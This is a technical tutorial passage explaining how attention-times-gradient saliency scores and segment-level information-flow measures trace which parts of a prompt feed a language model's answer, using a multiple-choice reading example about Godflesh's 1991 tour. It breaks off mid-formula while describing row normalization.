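# Tracing how parts of a prompt feed a language model's answer with attention saliency and information-flow metrics

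## Attention, gradients and the parts of a prompt

Attention saliency is a way to estimate which parts of a prompt a language model's answer drew on. Researchers use it mostly on prompts that contain a text and a question about it. They record numbers from inside the model as it answers and combine them into scores for how strongly one part of the prompt affected another. Many papers call these scores "information flow".

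The typical case is a reading test in which a model gets a passage and a question, and picks one of five options. One sentence of the passage contains the answer, and we want to know whether the model used it. We can't tell from its choice alone. A blind guess is right one time in five, and a model that learned the fact in training could answer correctly without the passage. A wrong choice is just as hard to interpret, because the model may not have used the sentence, or may have used it and made a mistake afterwards.

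### One question, five segments

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. One example in its appendix uses a passage about the band Godflesh's first North American tour, in 1991. The band missed the first concert because of permit issues, made it to the second date in Brooklyn, and later had trouble with its drum machine, but the tour ended well. The question is why the band missed its first concert.

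The appendix gives the answer (permit issues) but no options. In METER proper, every wrong option follows one of four patterns: a true but irrelevant fact, an unfounded claim, a reversal of cause and effect, or a contradiction of the passage. A set made up on that plan could be:

- A. The band's drum machine failed.
- B. The band ran into permit issues.
- C. The singer fell ill.
- D. The missed concert got the band into permit trouble.
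- E. The band had called off the whole tour.

Suppose the model answers B. The prompt then divides into segments, a segment being a marked span with one role:

| Segment | In the Godflesh prompt |
|---|---|
| Evidence | "Godflesh missed the first concert due to permit issues" |
| Non-evidence | The rest of the passage: the tour, Brooklyn, the drum machine, the good reception |
| Question | Why the band missed its first concert |
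| Selected option | Option B |
| Answer position | The colon after the word "Answer", which is the last token of the prompt |

The evidence label covers whatever annotators judge necessary for answering the question. Li and colleagues marked it by hand in 500 randomly drawn instances. Because this is a human judgment about the passage, a model may reach the same answer in another way. The selected option depends on the model's answer. If the model had answered A, the drum machine would be the selected option and B would be one of the four unselected options. The unselected options and the instruction at the top of the prompt belong to none of the five segments.

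Li and colleagues also tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They asked three large models whether each cause and effect had a causal link, without showing them the passage, and kept only the pairs for which all three answered no. This makes recall less likely but cannot exclude it, because the passages come from public datasets that a model may have seen in training.

### How one token affects another

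A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In METER, passages average 229 tokens, questions about a stated cause average 19, and the options for those questions average 18 each. A prompt therefore has roughly 336 tokens, not counting the instruction and labels.

For every token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that it updates in a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer adds the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately, and the output of attention, which is the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. If the vector at the final colon contains something about permits, attention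 brought it there. People who want to trace a prompt's influence therefore start with attention.

A layer's attention consists of several heads working in parallel. From each token's residual stream, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $t$ with the key of every token $i$ up to $t$ and turns the results into shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention weights. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), slightly adapted and leaving out normalization and positional encoding:

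$$A_{t,i}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad a_t=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}A_{t,i}\,v_i\Big)W_O$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors, $d$ is the number of entries in the key vector, softmax is the function that produces the shares, and $W_O$ is a matrix that converts the result back into the format of the residual stream. The head therefore carries $A_{t,i}\,v_iW_O$ from token $i$ to token $t$. Adding this up over the heads of a layer gives the message from $i$ to $t$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weight, which determines how much token $t$ receives from token $i$, is separable from the value vector, which determines what it receives.

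The condition $i\le t$ in the sum is the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity (*How Does Reasoning Flow?*, 2026). This makes the corresponding weights exactly zero, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

This makes the order of the prompt important. METER's template puts the passage first, then the question, then the options, then "Answer:". The question therefore cannot affect the model's vectors for "permit issues", and the flow from question to evidence is zero by construction. The tokens of option B can draw on the passage, the question and option A, but not on C, D or E. The final colon can draw on the whole prompt. Information from the evidence can reach the colon directly, or it can move into an option's tokens in an early layer and from there to the colon in a later one.

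A sequence of 336 tokens has about 56,000 pairs of an earlier and a later token, and each head in each layer has a weight for every pair. These are too many to read one by one, so researchers usually average the weights between segments.

Many of the largest weights are also uninformative. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the prompt, that receives much attention but contributes little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The sink's value vector tends to be short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares its length with that of a typical value vector in the same head and finds median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30 in five open-weight models. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.7 and "permit" a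 weight of 0.2, but the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the one for "permit". If the vector for "permit" has length 1, the contributions have sizes of 0.07 and 0.2, so "permit" contributes more despite its smaller weight.

Even a small contribution can have an effect, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the sinks' value vectors point away from those of the content tokens. Setting the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted the output of weakly contributing heads towards the content tokens, which suggests that the sink partly damps these heads' output.

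### Loss and gradient

At the answer position the model converts the last state of the residual stream into a probability for every token that could come next, among them the letters A to E. The cross-entropy loss for a given letter is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{letter})$$

If the model gives B a probability of 0.8, the loss for B is 0.22. The loss rises to 1.61 at a probability of 0.2, an even guess among five letters, and to 4.6 at 0.01. A low loss means the model gave the letter a high probability. It indicates a correct answer only if the analyst computed the loss for the correct letter.

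A gradient measures how fast the loss would change if one number in the computation changed slightly and the others did not. If the gradient for the attention weight from "permit" to a token in option B is −2, raising that weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.02 and make B slightly more likely. One backward pass, the same operation that training uses, computes the gradient for every attention weight.

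*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between sensitivity, which the gradient measures by itself, and importance, which is estimated by multiplying the gradient by the corresponding input. For example, the loss may be very sensitive to an attention weight that is almost zero, even though the model took almost nothing along that connection. The steep gradient shows only that a larger weight could have changed the loss, so it is multiplied by the actual weight to estimate importance.

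A gradient is also strictly local, so it is near zero wherever the loss is nearly flat, even if the input matters a great deal. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, gradient saturation, among the known weaknesses of such methods. It can easily arise in the Godflesh example. If the model gives B a probability of 0.999, no small change to any weight will change the loss much, and all the gradients shrink, even though the permit sentence may be the only reason the probability is so high.

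### Three families of measure

Attention weights alone show how each head divided its attention among the earlier tokens. Measures that combine attention with gradients scale each weight by how sensitive the loss was to it. Interventions show how the answer changes when researchers, for instance, delete the evidence or use attention blocking (preventing chosen tokens from attending to others in chosen layers).

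Most current work goes beyond attention weights alone, and *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) illustrates why. It tests the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni on multiple-choice questions about sound and video. In the later layers, the remaining attention to the video fell mainly on sinks, and no information from the sound or video reached the answer through those layers.

The choice between gradients and interventions depends partly on compute. An ordinary run of the model already produces attention weights, and gradients need one additional backward pass. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, points out that removing tokens one at a time takes another run for each token. For the average METER prompt, that means more than 300 runs. But an analyst who cares only about segments can delete the evidence as a block, in a single extra run. The backward pass still has the advantage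 of covering every pair of tokens in every layer at once, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand where to look.

### From pixels to prompts

The gradient half of the method comes from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a photograph classifier's class score with respect to every pixel. The absolute values of these derivatives formed an image called a saliency map. They justified the method with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the network near the given image as a linear function whose slopes rank the pixels. The maps also helped locate objects. On the localization task of a 2013 image-recognition challenge, they led to an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though the network had been trained only on class labels, not on object positions.

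Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the same first-order reasoning to find which attention heads a model could do without. They gave each head an imaginary switch, set to 1 for on and 0 for off, and took the gradient of the loss with respect to the switch. By the chain rule, this equals the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. They averaged the absolute value over many examples because they found that positive and negative contributions otherwise cancelled. Starting with the lowest-scoring heads, they could remove 20% of the heads of a translation model and 40% of those of BERT, an early language model, with no noticeable harm. This ranking worked better than one based on switching off each head in turn and measuring the drop in performance.

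Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, scored single attention weights rather than whole heads. Their saliency score is essentially the absolute value of an attention weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. They applied it to GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) as it classified short texts after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. They averaged the scores over pairs of tokens to measure three flows: from the example texts to the label words (such as "Positive"), from the label words to the answer position, which they call the target position, and among all other pairs. The flow from example texts to label words was strong in the early layers, and the flow from label words to the target position dominated in the later layers. They then tested the early-layer part of this account by blocking attention.

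The 2026 papers mostly keep this scheme and change what counts as a segment. Li and colleagues replaced the example texts with evidence, non-evidence and question, put the selected option in place of the label words, and compared the flows for right and wrong answers. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, used the steps of a model's written reasoning as segments to find out how much later steps and the final summary still depend on earlier ones. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) also uses the formula, for a model whose output is a safety level for a scene.

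Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, made a less visible change to the formula by using the loss of a probe instead of the language model's own loss. The probe is a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal vectors to tell false answers from true ones. They were studying hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, and measured the flow from the key words of a question to the key words of the model's answer. A high score therefore means that the probe's classification depended on the link between question and answer, not that the model used the question to write the answer.

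## Computing the score between two tokens

All of these papers build on a score for one pair of tokens in one layer. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$I_l(i,j)=\left|\sum_h A_{h,l}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)}\right|$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ runs over its heads, $A_{h,l}(i,j)$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. A high score means a strong flow of information from $j$ to $i$, which is opposite to the direction of attention, since $i$ attends to $j$. In the Godflesh prompt, if $i$ is a token in option B and $j$ is the word "permit", the score estimates how much the loss depended on the information that $i$ received from $j$ in layer $l$.

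### From prompt to score

The computation has six steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model once and keep the attention weights of every head in every layer.
2. Choose a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss for one answer letter at the answer position.
3. Run a backward pass from that loss to get the gradient for every attention weight.
4. Multiply each weight by its own gradient.
5. For each pair of tokens, add up the products over the heads of the layer.
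6. Take the absolute value.

This gives one square table per layer, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each sending token.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because many software libraries, when given a text as its own target, compute the loss over every token in it. An analyst who passes the whole prompt this way gets scores for predicting the passage, the question and the options as well as the answer letter, which is only one token among hundreds.

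In step 5, Wang and colleagues write a sum over heads in the formula but describe it as an average in the text. Within one model, the two differ only by a constant factor, the number of heads. This factor matters when comparing raw scores from models with different numbers of heads.

### What the product measures

The formula looks arbitrary until one works out the gradient. Drop the layer index and write $a_i$ for everything that attention adds to token $i$ in this layer:

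$$a_i=\sum_h\sum_j A_h(i,j)\,v^h_jW^h_O$$

Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_i$. This is a vector of the same length as the residual stream. It records how the loss would respond to a small push on token $i$'s vector in any direction, including everything that later layers do with that push. Raising $A_h(i,j)$ by a small amount adds that amount of $v^h_jW^h_O$ to $a_i$, so the gradient for the weight is

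$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h(i,j)}=\delta_i\cdot v^h_jW^h_O$$

Multiplying by the weight and adding up the heads gives

$$\sum_h A_h(i,j)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h(i,j)}=\delta_i\cdot\sum_h A_h(i,j)\,v^h_jW^h_O=\delta_i\cdot m_{j\to i}$$

where $m_{j\to i}$ is the message from $j$ to $i$. The saliency score is therefore the size of the dot product between the message and the loss gradient at the receiving token. The value vector, which plain attention weights leave out, comes in through the gradient.

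Suppose the residual stream had only two entries and $\delta_i$ were $(-2, 1)$. A message of $(0.4, 0.3)$ from "permit" has a dot product with $\delta_i$ of $-0.8+0.3=-0.5$, which gives a score of 0.5. A message of $(0.5, 1)$ from another token is more than twice as long but scores $-1+1=0$, because it points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. An attention sink usually gets a low score because its message is short.

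The dot product also estimates what would happen without the connection. To first order, setting the weights from $i$ to $j$ to zero changes the loss by minus the product:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{without}}-\mathcal{L}\approx-\,\delta_i\cdot m_{j\to i}$$

The product of −0.5 means that deleting the message from "permit" would raise the loss by about 0.5, so the message supported the answer. A positive product means the message worked against the answer. The absolute value in step 6 removes this distinction, so a token that made the answer much less likely can also score high. The estimate also assumes that the other attention weights stay fixed, whereas under most forms of attention blocking they increase to make up for the removed weight.

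In the last layer, a loss at the answer position depends only on the vector at that position. For every other token, $\delta_i$ is zero, so every score from evidence to option is also zero, however strongly the option's tokens attend to the evidence. This is a useful check on the code. In the layers just below, an option token can affect the loss only through information that reaches the answer position in the few remaining layers. The architecture therefore causes some decline in the flow from evidence to option towards the top of the network, so a plot showing this decline is weak evidence about how the model reasons.

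The other consequence is that the sum of a head's signed products over all pairs of tokens equals the head's output times its gradient, the quantity Michel and colleagues used to rank heads. An analyst can check the code by computing both and comparing them. A more direct test is to multiply a single weight by 0.99 and rerun the model. If the code is right, the loss changes by about −0.01 times the product for that weight.

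### Absolute value inside or outside the sum

Suppose that in one layer two heads connect an option token to "permit". The first has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, and the second has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of −2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives +0.5 and −0.4. Wang and colleagues print the absolute value outside the sum, which makes the score $|0.5-0.4|=0.1$. Moving it inside the sum would make the score $0.5+0.4=0.9$.

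The outer version estimates the effect of cutting the whole connection in that layer. Removing the first head's part lowers the loss by 0.5 and removing the second head's part raises it by 0.4, so the net change is 0.1. The inner version adds the sizes of the two effects, ignoring their signs, and gives 0.9. That total doesn't match any experiment people run, because changing the loss by 0.9 would require deleting the first head's contribution and doubling the second's.

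The two versions can also rank pairs differently. A second pair of tokens with products of +0.2 and +0.1 scores 0.3 under both versions. That is higher than the first pair's score under the outer version but much lower than its score under the inner version.

Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that both versions gave quite similar results. They give no numbers for the comparison, which concerns averages over many tokens in GPT2-XL. It suggests that the choice of version matters little for the broad pattern they describe, but it is much weaker evidence that the choice matters little for a particular pair of tokens or a small difference between two flows.

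Xu and colleagues place the absolute value inside because they later average the scores over whole reasoning steps, where positive and negative contributions could cancel. They add that signed scores could reveal where one part of a text suppresses another, which would require averaging positive and negative scores separately. The outer version is the natural choice for predicting the effect of blocking a connection in all heads at once. The inner one suits a search for where heads are active at all. Mixing the two in one comparison is a mistake, because the inner score is never smaller than the outer one and grows with disagreement between heads.

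### Choosing what to differentiate

A backward pass can start from any single number that the model computes. For a multiple-choice question, this is usually the loss for the correct letter or the loss for the letter the model chose, which are the same when the model is right. In the Godflesh example, they differ if the model picks A (the drum machine) instead of the correct answer, B (permit issues). A backward pass from the loss for A then shows which messages affected the probability of the drum machine, and one from the loss for B does the same for permit issues. To find out why the model made its mistake, one would usually start with the loss for A.

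A third possibility is a logit, a token's raw score before the softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the logit of a chosen token with respect to the vectors of the input tokens. In one of its examples, Llama-3.2 1B completes an instruction with "truthful", and the most influential earlier word is "deceive". The drawback for multiple choice is that part of the prompt, such as the instruction to pick one choice, could well raise the logits of all five letters equally. It would then get a high influence score without affecting which letter wins. The difference between two logits, such as B minus A, cancels any such equal increase.

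Liu and colleagues also try two quantities that do not depend on a particular token. The first is the direction in which a small change to the model's final vector would most alter the whole distribution of next words. They recommend it for tasks such as translation, where several continuations may be right. The second is the length of that final vector, which controls how sharply the probabilities are concentrated. They compared these two with the logit by blanking out the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens in Llama-3.2 3B and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. When the task was to predict a missing word, the average drops were 1.16 for the logit and 1.17 for each of the other two, against 0.23 for random tokens. In German-to-English translation they were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76, against 0.19. So the choice of quantity hardly affected which tokens scored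 highest. However, the result concerns whole tokens rather than attention connections, and neither task involves choosing between a right option and a carefully written wrong one, so it does not establish whether the choice matters for a benchmark like METER.

When the model writes out its reasoning first, a loss on the final letter covers only the last step. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that contain a worked example before the actual problem. Such an example may affect the final answer mainly by changing the reasoning that leads to it, so they computed the scores at each output step, using the loss on the token the model was writing. In one case, the number 160 from the example strongly influenced the incorrect step in the model's solution. They examined ten errors in which the model had copied from the example, and in all ten the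 copied tokens had a strong direct effect at the incorrect step.

Xu and colleagues also use the loss of each generated token, but for each loss they keep only the table row of the position that writes the token. Each score in that row therefore concerns the next word at that point, whereas with a loss on the answer letter, even the score from evidence to an option token concerns the answer. Their formula pairs the loss of token $t$ with the attention of token $t$, but a model predicts token $t$ at the position before it, so the code has to use that earlier position's row. Token $t$'s own attention is computed too late to affect its probability, so its gradient would be zero.

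The table sets these variants beside that of Luo and colleagues, who start from the loss of their hallucination probe:

| Work | Loss | Absolute value | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The task's loss, such as cross-entropy over the labels | Outside | Sum in the formula, average in the text |
| Yan and colleagues | Each output token | Outside | Sum |
| Xu and colleagues | Each generated token | Inside | Average, then each row divided by its total |
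| Luo and colleagues | Probe that detects hallucinations | Inside, going by the text | Average |
| Li and colleagues | Cross-entropy, label not named | Inside | Sum |

### Why confident answers get small scores

With a cross-entropy loss, gradient saturation follows an exact formula, and it can swamp the differences an analyst is looking for. Let $z_k$ be the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. For a loss on letter $c$, the gradients are

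$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c}=-(1-p_c),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq c)$$

The gradients for all the other tokens add up to $1-p_c$ as well. The backward pass starts from these gradients and multiplies them through the network, so every score in every layer has a factor of $1-p_c$.

With only two options this is easy to tabulate. The entries below are the factors by which the same messages count, depending on what the analyst differentiates:

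| Probability of the chosen option | Loss on the chosen option | Loss on the other option | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

If a model chooses B with a probability of 0.6 on one prompt and 0.99 on another, and the messages affect the logits identically, the scores on the first prompt are 40 times as high. A reader who compared the scores directly would wrongly conclude that the evidence mattered far more when the model was unsure.

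The table also shows why the label matters. Suppose an analyst always uses the loss for the correct option, and the model gives its choice a probability of 0.9 whether it is right or wrong. The factor is then 0.1 for right answers and 0.9 for wrong ones, so wrong answers get raw scores nine times as high even if the model used the prompt in the same way. Using the loss for the chosen option removes this gap, but wrong answers still get higher raw scores if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong.

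The loss changes less when the model is confident, and the score reflects this correctly, but only for small changes. Suppose the evidence contributes 4 points to a logit difference of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. The first-order estimate is that removing the evidence would raise the loss by $0.01\times4=0.04$. The logit difference would actually drop to 0.6 and the probability to 0.64, raising the loss by 0.43, about eleven times the estimate.

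Luo and colleagues' scores may show this effect. On two sets of trivia questions, their scores for flow out of the question's key words formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. They took the cluster near zero as a sign that the probe often judged an answer without relying on the question. But their probe also uses a cross-entropy loss, so when it is confident and right, the scores are near zero whatever it relied on. The clusters alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their experiments cutting off attention to the question's key words are better evidence because they directly measured the change in the probe's output.

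An analyst can remove the common factor $1-p_c$ by differentiating a logit difference, dividing the scores by $1-p_c$, or dividing each prompt's scores by their total. Dividing by row totals, as Xu and colleagues do, also removes it, because all the scores in a row come from the same loss. The division has to come before any averaging over prompts. Otherwise, in the two-option case, one prompt answered with a probability of 0.6 counts as much as 40 answered with 0.99. Rescaled scores are still only first-order estimates, because the layers between the message and the logits are also nonlinear.

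### The formula printed in METER

Li and colleagues state that they follow Wang and colleagues, but their appendix prints something else:

$$I_l=\sum_h\left|A_{h,l}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

The attention matrix is transposed, with rows and columns swapped, and there is no sign for an elementwise product. Read as ordinary matrix multiplication, the entry for $i$ and $j$ before the absolute value would be

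$$\sum_k A_h(k,i)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h(k,j)}$$

This combines the attention that every token $k$ pays to $i$ with the gradients for the attention that $k$ pays to $j$. The result has little to do with flow from $j$ to $i$, and it could be well above zero even where the causal mask rules out any flow. Adding only the missing elementwise product sign does not help, because it would multiply each weight by the gradient of the reverse connection, which the mask blocks.

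The transpose is most likely a typesetting error. The surrounding text defines $I_l(i,j)$ as the flow from $j$ to $i$ and refers to Wang and colleagues for details, and only the elementwise product without the transpose fits that description. The same passage calls the loss "the cross-entropy loss in our task" without naming the label. The label matters only for wrong answers, where it determines whether the scores concern the option the model chose or the correct one. This affects METER's main use of the scores, which is to compare right answers with wrong ones. The paper links to a public code repository, where both points are worth checking before reusing or reproducing the numbers.

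### Software and memory

Attention saliency needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on models that companies offer only through an interface. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on their questions but could trace information flow only in open-weight Qwen and Llama models.

Even with an open model, the default settings often make the attention weights or their gradients unavailable. Most current software uses fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention. These are fast because they compute attention in small blocks and never store the full table of weights, so there are no weights to multiply by the gradients. The analyst has to switch to a plain implementation, which many libraries call "eager", and request the attention weights as an output. PyTorch, the most common framework, also discards the gradients of intermediate results unless the code is set to keep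 them.

The number of weights in the tables is the number of layers times the number of heads times the square of the prompt length. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads and a prompt of 336 tokens has 130 million weights, which take up about 260 megabytes at two bytes each, and the gradients take up the same amount. At 8,000 tokens, the weights alone take up about 147 gigabytes, more than many graphics cards can hold. Code can avoid storing the gradients by multiplying them by the weights and summing over the heads as soon as the backward pass reaches each layer, but it still has to store the weights.

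The derivation above gives a way to avoid this. Since the score is $|\delta_i\cdot m_{j\to i}|$, the analyst can keep the fused kernel and save only the queries, keys, values and $\delta_i$, which all grow linearly with prompt length. The analyst can then recompute the attention weights one layer at a time, and only for the rows of interest, such as the tokens of the selected option and the answer position.

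Time is a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a short translation prompt, using an ordinary workstation graphics card. They switched off gradients for the model's parameters, since this kind of analysis does not need them. The total time grows when every generated token has its own loss, because each loss requires a separate backward pass.

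Numerical precision can also matter because of the confidence effect. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a probability of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1. If the software computes the loss in that format, $1-p_c$ becomes zero and all the scores may become zero too. Computing the loss in 32 bits or using a logit difference prevents this.

### Can attention weights replace the score?

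Yan and colleagues wanted to correct a model while it was writing, but saliency scores would have required too much computation because they need a backward pass at every step. In an appendix, they compared maps of attention weights with maps of saliency scores for a few right and wrong answers. They first set the attention to the first token to zero, because that token acts as an attention sink and would have dominated the maps. The resulting maps looked very similar, and they concluded that attention could serve as an approximate substitute for saliency.

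Their evidence is a few pictures. They chose layers where the pattern was pronounced, and they report no correlation. Some similarity is inevitable because the attention weight is one of the two factors in the score, so a token with almost no attention will rarely get a high score. But a token that receives much attention can still get a low score if the message it sends makes no difference to the loss.

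The form of the comparison also favours agreement between attention and saliency. Each map shows how much a single token received from the tokens before it, which is one row of the table. Within a row, $\delta_i$ is the same for every sending token, so attention and saliency can differ only through the value vectors. Between rows and between layers, $\delta_i$ can vary enormously, while the attention weights in every row and head still sum to one. The last layer is the extreme case. With a loss at the answer position, an option token's scores there are all zero, yet its attention weights look as large as in any other layer. An average from one segment to another covers many rows, and plots of flow usually compare layers, so similar maps for single rows are no reason to expect similar averages.

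The comparison does support a more modest use of attention weights, which is choosing where to intervene. Yan and colleagues needed a way to flag suspicious tokens in a worked example with little computation. They flagged tokens that attended strongly to themselves, and so had taken in little from their surroundings, then cut the attention from the output position to those tokens. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9% on one set of 254 mathematics problems and from 70.3% to 71.2% on another set of 1,319. They could use these accuracy figures to check whether the intervention had helped. An analyst who reports the flows themselves as the result has no such check and needs the gradients.

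## Combining token scores into flows between segments

The computation so far gives about 56,000 scores per layer for the average METER prompt. To compare the evidence with the rest of the passage, an analyst averages these scores over segments to get segment flows, where S(X→Y) is the flow from segment X to segment Y.

### The procedure

1. Mark the segments by recording which token positions belong to each.
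2. For each flow, list every pair of a receiving token in Y and a sending token in X.
3. Average the saliency scores of these pairs.
4. Repeat this for every layer.
5. Average over the layers, then over the prompts.

In symbols, the flow in layer $l$ is

$$S_l(X\to Y)=\frac{1}{|C_{XY}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in C_{XY}} I_l(i,j),\qquad C_{XY}=\{(i,j): i\in Y,\ j\in X\}$$

where $|C_{XY}|$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the evidence were just "permit issues" and the option had two tokens. If the four scores were 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the flow from evidence to option would be 0.25.

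In step 1, tokenizing the whole prompt once and looking up each segment's positions is safer than tokenizing each segment separately. Tokenizers often join a space or punctuation mark to a neighbouring word, so segments tokenized separately can have different token boundaries. In step 5, averaging within each prompt first gives every prompt the same weight, whereas pooling the pairs from all prompts would give the longest passages the most weight.

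Li and colleagues report five flows. The pair counts below are for a prompt of average length with 12 tokens of evidence, roughly what the permit sentence would take:

| Flow | Token pairs |
|---|---|
| Evidence → selected option | 216 |
| Non-evidence → selected option | 3,906 |
| Question → selected option | 342 |
| Selected option → answer position | 18 |
| All remaining pairs | about 51,800 |

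The remaining pairs include the 12 that link the evidence directly to the answer position. Even if each of those had a score of 1 and all other remaining pairs had 0, the last flow would be only 0.0002. An analyst who wants to know whether the answer position draws directly on the evidence therefore has to report the direct flow separately. The paper prints the set of remaining pairs twice, once with pairs in which a token attends to itself and once without, so anyone reproducing the last flow should check the code for these pairs.

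When Wang and colleagues measure the flow from text to label words, their formula counts everything before a label word as text. In their prompts, a labelled example consists of "Review:", the review text, "Sentiment:" and the label word. For the second example, the formula therefore counts not only the review text but also the words "Review:" and "Sentiment:" and the whole first example, including its label.

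They use the average over all other pairs as a benchmark for this flow and for the one from label words to the answer position. This benchmark is easy to exceed because most of those pairs connect tokens that have little to do with the answer. A stricter benchmark for METER would be the flow into the same option from random spans of the passage, each as long as the evidence. Sampling many spans would also show how much the flow varies by chance.

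### Mean, sum and maximum

Suppose an option token receives information from ten evidence tokens, one with a score of 0.8 and nine with 0, and from 200 other passage tokens with a score of 0.01 each:

| Source | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Non-evidence | 0.01 | 2.0 |

The flow from the evidence is eight times as strong as the flow from the non-evidence if we average the token scores, but the non-evidence flow is two and a half times as strong if we sum them. The mean is the right choice for testing whether a typical evidence token mattered more than a typical token elsewhere, while the sum is closer to each segment's total contribution.

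However, the sum of saliency scores can greatly overstate the effect of removing a segment, because the scores have no sign. If 100 of the 200 products were +0.01 and 100 were −0.01, the scores would still add up to 2.0, but blocking all 200 connections would leave the loss unchanged to first order. Adding up the signed products and taking the absolute value only at the end gives a first-order estimate of how much attention blocking would change the loss.

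Summing token scores is a particular problem for long segments. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in irrelevant text and asked Llama-2-7B for it. They tested seven saliency methods, not including the attention-gradient score. They scaled each method's token scores to sum to one, then measured the combined share of the instruction, the password sentence and the question. This share fell steeply as the irrelevant text grew to 4,000 tokens. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods were close to a baseline that gives every token the same score.

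Part of this fall comes simply from having more irrelevant tokens. If 100 relevant tokens each score 20 times as high as an irrelevant one, they get 83% of the total when there are 400 irrelevant tokens and 34% when there are 3,900. A falling share therefore doesn't show by itself that a method has become worse at telling relevant from irrelevant tokens. Closeness to the baseline is better evidence, because a method that reaches it no longer separates the two at all. Zhang and colleagues also found high scores on punctuation and on common words such as "the" and "is". These tokens occur in every segment, so it helps to compute the flows with and without them.

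A third option is the maximum. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, compared two scores that use attention weights without gradients. Both start from the final layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over heads. The attention-mass score adds up the attention that an answer token pays to all tokens of a passage. The top-attention score takes only the largest of these weights. Each is then averaged over the answer tokens:

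$$s_{\text{mass}}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{u\in Y}\sum_{v\in C}A_{u,v},\qquad s_{\text{top}}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{u\in Y}\max_{v\in C}A_{u,v}$$

Here $Y$ is the set of answer tokens and $C$ is the set of passage tokens. For each question, the test used one passage that supports the correct answer and two that another model had rewritten so that they no longer supported it. The researchers ran each passage separately with the question and the correct answer, then ranked the three passages by score. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question 1 if the supporting passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/3 if it ranks third, and averages these values over all questions.

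Top attention reached 0.792 and attention mass 0.588. Random ranking would give 0.611, so attention mass did no better than chance, probably because the three passages were similar in topic and style and each received about the same total attention. Only the true passage reliably contained the words that the answer tokens could match, and a single strong match raises the maximum much more than the sum.

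The maximum also depends on segment length, because a longer segment has more chances to contain a high score. This hardly matters for passages of similar length. In METER, it would favour the non-evidence, which would have 217 tokens in the prompt above, compared with 12 for the evidence.

### Normalizing by row

Xu and colleagues normalize the scores before they average them over reasoning steps. They divide each score by the total of its row, so that the scores for everything token $t$ received add up to one:

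$$\tilde s_{t\leftarrow k}=\frac{I_{t\leftarrow k}}{\sum_{k'\le t}I_{t\leftarrow k'}+\varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. They then pool the normalized scores, averaging over all pairs from step $i$ to step $j$:

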